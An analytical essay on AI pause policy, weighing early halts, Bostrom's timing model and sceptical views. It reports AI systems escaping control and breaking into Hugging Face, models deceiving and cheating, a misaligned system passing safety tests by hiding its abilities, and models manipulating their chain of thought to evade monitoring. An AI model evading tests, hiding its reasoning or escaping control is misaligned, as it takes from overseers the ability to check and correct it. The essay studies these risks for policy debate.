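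Developers have shown some restraint. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks, and later announced short waits between models. So companies will accept a small, certain loss to avoid a larger, uncertain one. Neither step came close to an open-ended halt, which would cost them much more.

### The cost of halting too early

Advocates of an early halt acknowledge that it has drawbacks. PauseAI says that people might miss out on the benefits of AI if a pause comes before the risks are large enough. Scher and colleagues expect that their proposed agreement would mean giving up useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the US lead in AI. They also expect inspections to expose some sensitive information, and they acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers to monitor chips and researchers.

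Advocates of an early halt would still rather stop unnecessarily than too late, because governments can lift a halt but people may never regain control from a model that has taken it. The technology investor Ralston (2026) warns of this permanent loss of control in *Stop!*, a plea to AI developers.

Advocates of an early halt would keep it narrow to limit the harm from a false alarm. PauseAI would restrict only the largest and most general models, exempting most medical AI and self-driving cars, and would approve particular training runs if their safety could be assured. It would also pause relevant hardware improvements to prevent a compute overhang. Ralston adds that people have barely begun to use the models they already have, so they could keep benefiting from AI for some time without stronger ones.

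Scher and colleagues would introduce their agreement in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust. This reduces the harm from acting too early, but it also delays the protection the agreement would provide.

A halt is only reversible if somebody can decide when to end it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that it remains unclear which conditions should end a halt. MIRI suggests several, including a record of solving alignment problems (getting AI systems to act as people intend) over many years and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. PauseAI would resume development once people could build provably safe AI, so its pause would become a permanent ban if such proof turned out to be impossible.

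### Would an early halt last long enough?

An early halt has to last longer than a late one, because it begins when people have done less of the necessary safety research. This is the weakest step in the argument. A halt with a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years but only a 36 percent chance of lasting twenty.

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that a halt can't be sustained, because nobody can verify frontier capability and knowledge can't be taken back once it has spread. When the US government acted against Anthropic's models in June, the company noted that the vulnerability at issue could already be reproduced in rival systems. The institute would prefer controls on the most dangerous uses of AI.

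Scher and colleagues concede part of this. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint halt without global enforcement would probably last a couple of years before another country caught up. Even the full agreement they propose might fail, because world leaders could suspect a secret project somewhere and have to choose between tolerating it and leaving the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

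Better algorithms would also weaken the limits. By the trend MIRI cites, the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at MIRI's limit could produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start. If a ban on research halved the rate of progress, the figure would be about 16. So the agreement has to restrict research as well as computing power, even though MIRI thinks restricting research is normally a bad idea.

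Their main reply is that frontier AI depends on hardware that governments can find. Training requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. The agreement would prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside monitored facilities. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors could check how people used the chips without judging how capable a model was, which answers part of the objection about verification. Secret work on algorithms would be harder to detect. MIRI relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find it, and on the fact that few people have the right skills, probably no more than tens of thousands.

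Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt could be worthwhile even if it didn't last. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough. They expect enforcement to become harder as chips spread and governments build secret facilities. This is a good answer to people who think a later halt would be easier to enforce. It is less convincing to people who expect any halt to be short, because they have to ask when a few months or years would most help safety researchers.

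## The case for moving fast now and pausing just before deployment

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that developers should build highly capable AI quickly, then pause briefly before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He agrees with Soares that superintelligence might kill everyone. But about 170,000 people already die every day, and he thinks a safe superintelligence could cure disease and reverse ageing, so never building it would also lead to deaths that could have been prevented.

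Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, whereas critics often compare AI developers to people playing Russian roulette with humanity. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation might kill her at once, but if it works, she gains many years of better health. She might sensibly wait for a more skilful surgeon, but only for a short time.

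Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts people who might exist in the future. He doesn't claim the person-affecting view is right overall, and he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Launch now or never

The simplest model offers only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If the launch succeeds, everyone's death rate falls permanently to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

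(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent, or below 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. Because x is the probability of human extinction and doesn't include a loss of control that people survive, these limits aren't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed out that under this model it would also be acceptable to kill 97 percent of people outright so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" would be misleading. The model does not account for how unequally the gains and losses fall, for example.

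### How long to wait

Waiting gives safety researchers time to reduce the risk, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the best wait is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- t* is the best wait in years.
- p₀ is the probability that AI would kill everyone if it were launched today.
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
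- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or 0.000714.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 percent a year gives r = 0.105.

If the number in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch immediately. When the risk falls by 10 percent a year, that number is 5.37 times the initial risk, p₀. An initial risk of 5 percent gives 0.27, so the best choice is not to wait. A risk of 20 percent gives 1.07 and a wait of about eight months, and a risk of 50 percent gives 2.68 and a wait of 9.4 years. These results match Bostrom's table, which is also the source of the figures below.

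| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

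(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years in place of 31.4, a misprint that a commenter found by rerunning the model.)

The longest waits come when safety research makes slow progress, because very fast progress would soon finish the work and no progress would leave no reason to wait.

The initial risk that launching will kill everyone matters so much because it determines how much a year of waiting gains. About 2.5 percent of people die in that year. If a year of safety work cuts the risk by a tenth, it removes 5 percentage points from a 50 percent risk, which makes waiting worthwhile, but only half a point from a 5 percent risk. At that rate of progress, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has dropped to 18.6 percent, whatever it was at the start, so the best plan in this model is to launch even with a risk that high.

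### Impatience and risk aversion

People may care less about years of life far in the future. If they discount the future by 3 percent a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 2.6 years at a 20 percent risk, and from 9.4 years to 11.3 at a 50 percent risk.

Discounting has an even larger effect on the choice between launching now and never. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and the 40 years people now have left are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching is still worthwhile then falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. The 97 percent figure depends on people caring as much about their lives a thousand years from now as about next year.

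Discounting can instead favour an earlier launch if life after a successful launch is also much better, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. If life becomes twice as good and the discount rate is 3 percent, the best time to launch in the model is immediately at a 20 percent risk and after 6.7 years at a 50 percent risk.

Most people would also refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Bostrom models this reluctance with a utility function in which each extra year is worth less than the one before, and he takes its curvature from health economics. With the same discount rate and quality of life, the waits rise to 1.1 years for a 20 percent risk and 8.4 years for a 50 percent risk. This caution makes the plan only slightly safer, because the risk remaining at launch is still about 18 percent in the first case and 21 percent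 in the second.

### Why wait at the end?

In the models so far, a year of safety work is equally useful whenever it happens, so it doesn't matter whether people wait before or after building the dangerous system. Bostrom's case for a late pause depends on his claim that safety research is most productive once the system exists.

He divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, though he avoids an exact definition. Until then, safety researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. Phase 2 is the pause between having AGI and deploying it at scale. Researchers can then study AGI itself while slowly increasing its capabilities, build oversight into it, and use it to speed up their own work. Their progress slows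 as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is available today. The risk falls by 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for five years and 2 percent a year after that. It therefore drops by about 30 percent in roughly the first four months and by nearly half in the first 16 months. Over the following five years, it drops by less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause in this scenario is about four months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 16 months for a risk of 20 or 50 percent, and just over six years for 80 percent or more.

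The length of the pause depends on these assumed rates. If safety work after AGI progressed at a steady 5 percent a year, the best pause in the same model would be about four weeks for a 20 percent risk. There is good reason to expect some improvement once researchers can study the real system, but much less reason to expect a burst of exactly this size, especially if the most capable systems are also the hardest to understand.

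Bostrom also calculates the best timing if people can shorten Phase 1. Suppose AGI would otherwise arrive in ten years, and safety work before then reduces the risk by 5 percent a year. At a risk of 20 or 50 percent, the best choice in his model is to build AGI immediately, if possible, and launch it after a 16-month pause, almost nine years ahead of schedule. At a risk of 95 percent, the best choice is to keep the original date.

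A takeoff would shorten Phase 1 whether or not anyone wanted it to. In Bostrom's model, this favors a longer pause at the end, because researchers would have done less safety work by the time AGI arrived. With an initial risk of 80 percent, the best pause is 16 months if AGI is ten years away but more than six years if it is available now. Early signs of a takeoff would therefore be a reason to prepare for a late pause, because pausing at the first signs would use up time when safety work is least productive.

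The best length for the pause also depends on what else changes people's risk of dying. Near-AGI systems might raise that risk, for instance by helping people build bioweapons. If they doubled the death rate, the best pause for a 20 percent risk in the first scenario would fall from 16 months to less than seven. Medical advances would favor a longer pause. If people could expect ageing to slow by 90 percent within five years, Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI, since most people alive today would still be alive to benefit.

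For a decision about a takeoff, the model's most serious weakness is that it puts all the danger from the new system at launch. Developers can use AGI inside the company to build its successor long before they deploy it at scale, and it could escape or take control during that time. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's control in 2026 did so before anyone had made a decision about deployment. If Phase 2 carries its own risk of losing control, the work that makes a late pause attractive also exposes people to the danger it is meant to reduce. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, but he expects his reasoning to carry over to more gradual cases.

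### Letting test results decide

Nobody will know the exact risk when AGI arrives. In another of Bostrom's models, the risk at that point is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work reduces it over time, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another 20 percent. A system with a risk of 30 percent, for example, fails a test 30 percent of the time.

Each test result updates the estimated risk by Bayes' rule. By the first test, safety work has reduced the average of the seven possible risks from 50 percent to 40 percent. A pass lowers that average to about 24 percent, and a fail raises it to about 64 percent. One pass is weak evidence, but a run of passes makes the higher risks unlikely. The tests are good at identifying terrible systems but poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

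The best plan is then to decide whether to launch or keep working based on the test results so far. In the scenario in which AGI is available today, the average wait under this plan is 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years if it is 50 percent and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a scenario with faster safety progress in later years, testing instead shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk at launch, from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. People are better off with testing in both scenarios because they avoid long delays for systems that are probably safe.

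This is the most useful of the models for people facing ambiguous signs, because they don't have to choose a date in advance. But it assumes that dangerous systems fail more tests. Criticising Amodei in *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment or its full abilities. He says evidence of the awareness needed to do this is already emerging in current systems. A system that recognised the tests could pass all of them, and each pass would make people more confident without good reason. Bostrom adds that tests are only valuable if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results.

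### Counting future generations

The waits become much longer if the aim is to protect humanity's future, because extinction would end that future and ordinary deaths would not. Bostrom himself argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even very long delays could in theory be best if they made extinction less likely.

Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), as Bostrom summarises it, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the background risk that builds up while people wait. In the model, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

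A small change to Bostrom's formula shows how much this matters. Suppose people want to maximise humanity's chance of surviving until a successful launch, and such a launch would end the background risk. The yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity then replaces the 2.5 percent annual death rate in the formula. The waits below assume safety work reduces the risk from AI by 10 percent a year. The two background risks are made up for illustration.

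| Initial risk from AI | Existing people only | Humanity's survival, 1% background risk a year | Humanity's survival, 0.1% background risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | at once | at once | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 8 years | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 17 years | 38 years |

Someone who thinks other threats are nearly as dangerous as AI could therefore still favour a fairly early launch. For most other people who care about future generations, Bostrom's short waits are not nearly long enough.

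Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) is about how long to run a risky AI rather than how long to wait for a safer one. But he and Bostrom agree that longer lives can justify larger risks.

Even a little concern for future people greatly lengthens the wait before launch. A LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if people alive today were willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. If the initial risk is 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the wait rises from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch drops from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

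The change is so large because existing people lose little by waiting a little longer than the formula's optimum. In the same example, the optimal wait gives them a life expectancy of about 1,121 years. Waiting five years lowers that only to 1,094 years and cuts the risk at launch to 12 percent. The model's precise dates are therefore only a weak argument against waiting a few more years.

### Whose view counts, and who consents?

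Many critics object to leaving out future people. One LessWrong commenter argued that by the same logic, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Haggstrom accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for speed while being able to fall back, if challenged, on the modest claim that he was only exploring one moral view.

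In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom argues in his defence that the interests of existing people are one part of a more plausible moral view, so working out what they imply is worthwhile. He adds that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. He concedes that readers may well quote his conclusions without the qualifications. The critics are right that some of his own sentences lack these qualifications. For example, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future people don't count.

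Jan Kulveit, another commenter, points out that existing people may care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They may also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He would leave the wish for humanity to continue to a separate analysis. That is a large omission, since people alive now have that wish. It is unclear how strong it is. Haggstrom expects that most people would reject even a 1 percent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, though he offers no survey. But one commenter cites a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked about it in the simplest way.

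The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A patient risks her own life and can refuse the operation, but a developer who launches superintelligence risks everyone's life. Haggstrom would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, but accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent in the paper. When Kulveit made a similar objection, Bostrom answered that the tradeoffs are worth analysing whoever makes the decision, and that the real process probably won't be ideal or fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who has the right to act on the result.

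The best time to launch also differs from person to person. Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to benefit from an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Younger and healthier people could wait longer for a safer system. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore shorten the best delay.

### Would everyone live longer?

Several commenters objected that a life expectancy of 1,400 years is arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary and said he had picked it to illustrate the point. The exact number matters less than it seems to if people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, even an endless life would be worth only about 2 percent more than one of 1,400 years.

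Who would receive the treatment matters more. One commenter suggested that only billionaires might. If one person in a hundred got the full 1,400 years and everyone else lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years. In the simplest model, the greatest risk worth taking would then fall from 97 percent to 25 percent. The models also treat death as the worst possible outcome. Another commenter worried that a few powerful people might use AI to dominate everyone else permanently, which could be worse than dying and would justify more caution.

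Ageing research or cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) might save some lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in either would be a reason to wait longer, but thinks that few people would choose cryonics and that ageing research has so far advanced slowly.

### Could developers brake at the last moment?

One LessWrong commenter compared Bostrom's plan to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last second. Advocates of an early halt similarly expect developers to find it hardest to stop when they are closest to an enormous reward. Bostrom himself lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

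The pause Bostrom finds most attractive is one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take extra precautions. This requires no new regulator, and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he says that any lead is now only a few months, and even the AI Futures Project's estimate of about a year is shorter than the 16 months his own model often recommends. A four-month lead would still cover the period in which he expects safety work to be most productive. To pause for longer, a company would need its rivals to stop too. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about level, both countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle.

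If developers raced to AGI and then found that they couldn't pause, people would bear the risk that a pause would have removed. In the scenario where AGI is available today, a 16-month pause for safety work would lower a system's risk from 50 percent to about 26 percent.

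## The case for waiting for firm evidence

Bostrom and the advocates of an early halt both expect that somebody will have to stop at some point. Many other people would carry on until the evidence of danger is much firmer. Some doubt that a takeoff is coming. Others worry more about China, distrust rules written before anyone understands the problem, or expect developers to stop on their own if they see danger. These reasons aren't always consistent with each other, and answering each one would require different evidence.

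### Is the loop strong enough?

Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a simplified model, feedback sustains itself when each gain in capability leads to another at least as large. At a tenth to a fifth of that strength, a 10 percent gain leads to another of 1 to 2 percent, then to much smaller ones, for a total of about 11 to 12.5 percent. Capability would still rise as companies added chips and money, but the feedback couldn't sustain that growth by itself.

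His estimate depends on diminishing returns. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reports that OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments grow as tokens raised to a power a, then a = ln 1.6 / ln 124, or about 0.1, and doubling the experiments would take roughly a thousand times as many tokens. By contrast, a 2026 model by Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The comparison is loose, because researchers use tokens for much besides experiments, and better-planned experiments may teach them more.

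Other sceptics point to different obstacles. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will look closer to linear than exponential, because adding agents and computing power also adds waste and repetition. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* notes that models can write and check their own practice problems in mathematics and coding, but other fields may need new methods that learn from far less data. The computer scientist Yann LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

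*Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional, is the clearest reply to METR's November report. Its author, Dean Ball, works at OpenAI but was writing in his own name. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology helps people make better versions of it, as iron tools helped smiths make better iron. In strong recursion, the technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. METR measured gains on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspects that human researchers did most of the specifying. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion.

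The distinction matters less for safety than it may seem. Ball himself thinks weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year than anyone has yet seen and make the best models considerably more dangerous. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that AI research will stay beyond models' abilities. He argues that AI research, like mathematics, has answers that people can check, so models can practise it thousands of times.

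Naam says more than most sceptics about what would change his mind. He asks for better data, says his conclusion should change with it, and ends his second essay with things to track and predictions about new data from Anthropic. One of his September arguments, that progress showed no sign of accelerating, looks weaker after METR's report. Ball's standard, a system that develops its successor on its own, is clear in principle, but applying it would require someone to judge how much of the planning people still did.

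### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even very capable models would change the world suddenly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they treat AI as a normal but powerful technology that people can govern with familiar tools. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan compares AI to electricity and expects its effects to take decades.

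One reason is what he calls the "decide, execute, deliver sandwich". A software engineer spends about a third of her time deciding what to build, a third writing code and a third checking, delivering and maintaining the result. If AI made the coding instant, she would still need two-thirds of the time, so she would work only 1.5 times as fast. METR's guess implies that AI alone has already made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap suggests that frontier research may not have the same bottlenecks as ordinary software work.

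Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test AI on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail those tests long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They regard AI deception as an engineering problem, and think better AI will also help people detect it.

This argument is more convincing about banks and hospitals than about AI laboratories. The OpenAI agents that escaped in 2026 were still being tested when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, argues that a person launched the agents and that a physical firewall would have stopped them. That is a good reason to think people can still control such systems, but the missing firewall also means that a developer failed to take the precautions that the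 normal-technology view relies on.

### Resilience instead of a single forecast

Narayanan and Kapoor reject basing policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but for AI catastrophe there is no past record or precise model. Estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and people can't be sure whether a restriction would lower or raise the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state should limit its citizens' freedom only for reasons those citizens can't reasonably reject.

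They would rather make society resilient by preparing, before any harm occurs, to limit the damage. They favour early-warning systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. To guard against AI-designed viruses, they would control access to dangerous materials, which also works against terrorists who don't use AI. Such measures help whether or not a takeoff is coming, whereas a halt does more good than harm only if the danger is real. In a later guide to the essay, Normal Tech contrasts this approach with "the false comfort of prediction".

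Some advocates of waiting for firm evidence oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. They argue that restrictions could leave thousands of services dependent on the same model, so a single flaw could expose them all, as happened when worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows. Fewer outsiders would also be able to study the models or use them for defence.

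But resilience can also mean betting on one forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously support open models, which anyone can download, while conceding that these might make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise policymakers to be ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Measures that help under every forecast are much safer, and people who want a halt could support nearly all of them.

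Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They consider the speed at which people adopt AI for important tasks a key thing to watch, but set no level at which policymakers should act. Adoption is also a poor measure of danger inside a laboratory, because a takeoff could be well under way while most businesses were still using last year's models.

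### The race with China

American politicians gave a different reason for continuing when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us", according to TheWrap's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. He repeated the point two days later, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). President Trump also rejected a slowdown, telling CBS that "who wins AI wins". He dismissed the warnings of catastrophe as "a hoax", as The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown* recounts.

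Someone who fears that a halt would mainly help a less careful rival needs evidence about whether China would stop too and whether inspectors could confirm that it had. Neither Trump nor Johnson named any such condition in these remarks.

Their argument is hard to combine with the normal-technology view. If AI transforms economies over decades, a short lead in building models matters little, and a country's power depends more on how well it uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that accidents caused by careless adoption happen mostly at home, so governments have no obvious reason to compete by being less careful. Nuclear power didn't lead to an arms race as nuclear weapons did. If whoever wins the AI race wins everything, AI is much closer to the technology that advocates of a halt fear.

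The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks competition makes a complete halt impossible and a slowdown nearly useless. He argues that halving the rate of progress would only move an intelligence explosion from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. He doubts that safety researchers could use the extra years, since an explosion would leave them behind anyway. This is the weak point in his argument, because five years of work before an explosion might change what people build. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially.

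### Rules written too early

A government that acts before it understands the danger may also regulate the wrong thing. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, quotes Johnson's warning against an emergency moratorium: "It's got to be done right". Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a law that labels all AI in insurance "high-risk". The label would apply both to a system that decides claims and to one that only reads scanned forms.

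Ball fears that rules against a takeoff will end up restricting any use of AI to improve AI, including the systems that developers use to monitor agents and study alignment. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* similarly objects that Miotti's proposed ban might prevent people from developing AI that could design vaccines against the viruses they fear.

Ball still wants some rules now. He would require the largest companies to give outside evaluators access, disclose worrying incidents and undergo audits, and he supports laws to keep the development of new models under practical human control. This position is stronger than simply opposing regulation, because evaluators and disclosures would supply some of the evidence needed to decide later whether to call a halt.

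Other critics suspect the companies' motives. National Review's editors argued, in an editorial quoted in The Week, that Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit if the government were "to entrench them as virtual utilities". A costly licence could keep smaller competitors out. A joint halt might also keep the leaders in front, though it would cost them the revenue from better models. But a company can profit from a rule that the public needs anyway, so its motives are weak evidence about whether the danger is real. The editors conceded that the executives might know of troubling developments they hadn't revealed. If they do, publishing the evidence would do more to allay suspicion than another warning would.

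### Leaving the decision to developers

Vice President JD Vance argued that the companies can already prevent bad outcomes. "If you're building Frankenstein," he said, "stop." Johnson likewise had no objection if they chose to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

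This approach has an advantage, since developers see the evidence first and can act without waiting for a law. But it leaves each of them to decide what counts as danger, and Vance set no public test. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had already called for slower progress by the time he spoke. They wanted to act together, though, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, also quoted in The Week, calls this a prisoner's dilemma and says that governments exist to solve such problems. Marcus, who doesn't believe a singularity is imminent, agrees that people could switch the systems off but says they don't because of greed.

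A delayed release like Meta's is also weak evidence of restraint, because the company can still use the model to build the next one.

### Forecasts that were too slow

People who wait for firm evidence need to estimate how much time they have, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast models improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Naam admits that he could make the same mistake. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. Three years later, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had taken 88 hours to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous in mathematics.

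People have often overestimated how quickly AI would change the wider world. Mounk remembers a technologist promising in 2017 that robots would be building skyscrapers on a green field within 18 months. AI now writes most code, yet Narayanan says the number of software engineers is still growing. Noahpinion observes that the world remains much the same even though models now match or beat people at most mental tasks.

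A takeoff depends on whether better models will keep making research faster, and neither record settles that. Naam notes that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had led him to expect. High scores therefore don't prove that AI can sustain its own improvement. But the record is evidence against confident predictions that models will be unable to do such work for many years.

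Thezvi concludes from this uncertainty that a plan is bad if it fails either when the crucial events happen in 2027 or when they don't. Waiting for firm evidence easily works if they don't happen that year. If they do, it works only if the evidence arrives while people can still act on it, and forecasters who underestimated how fast capabilities would advance could also underestimate how soon people need to act.

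## The case for limiting the pace and fixing triggers in advance

Limiting the pace of progress is a compromise between halting and waiting. Developers would slow down now, while the signs are ambiguous, and agree in advance what evidence would make them do more. Mild pacing does much less harm than a halt if no takeoff is under way. If one is, people will already have agreed on a response and won't have to argue about it when time is short. Many supporters work at the companies that would have to slow down, so critics question their motives as well as their plans.

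### The calls for pacing

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, so that society and alignment research could keep up. The blogger Reece (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found this hard to take seriously. He noted that a pause would be convenient for a company that was already bringing in billions of dollars and would continue to do so while its competitors stood still.

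On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time Willison described it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", as Fortune (2026) reports, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they were asking for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. People who disagree about the danger can support such preparation, as they can MIRI's "Off Switch".

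By September both men wanted to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

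Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act as agents and researchers could learn little from them about dangerous ones. Current models sometimes deceive and cheat, so there is much more to study. He believes "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Bostrom also expects safety research to become more productive as models improve, but he would save most of the waiting for the end, while Amodei thinks the productive period has already begun.

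His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately, without waiting for its competitors.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
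- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI checks how its models behave mainly by monitoring their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that the company's evaluations show it can rely on this less and less, because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards. He also acknowledges a strong argument for speed, which is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI.

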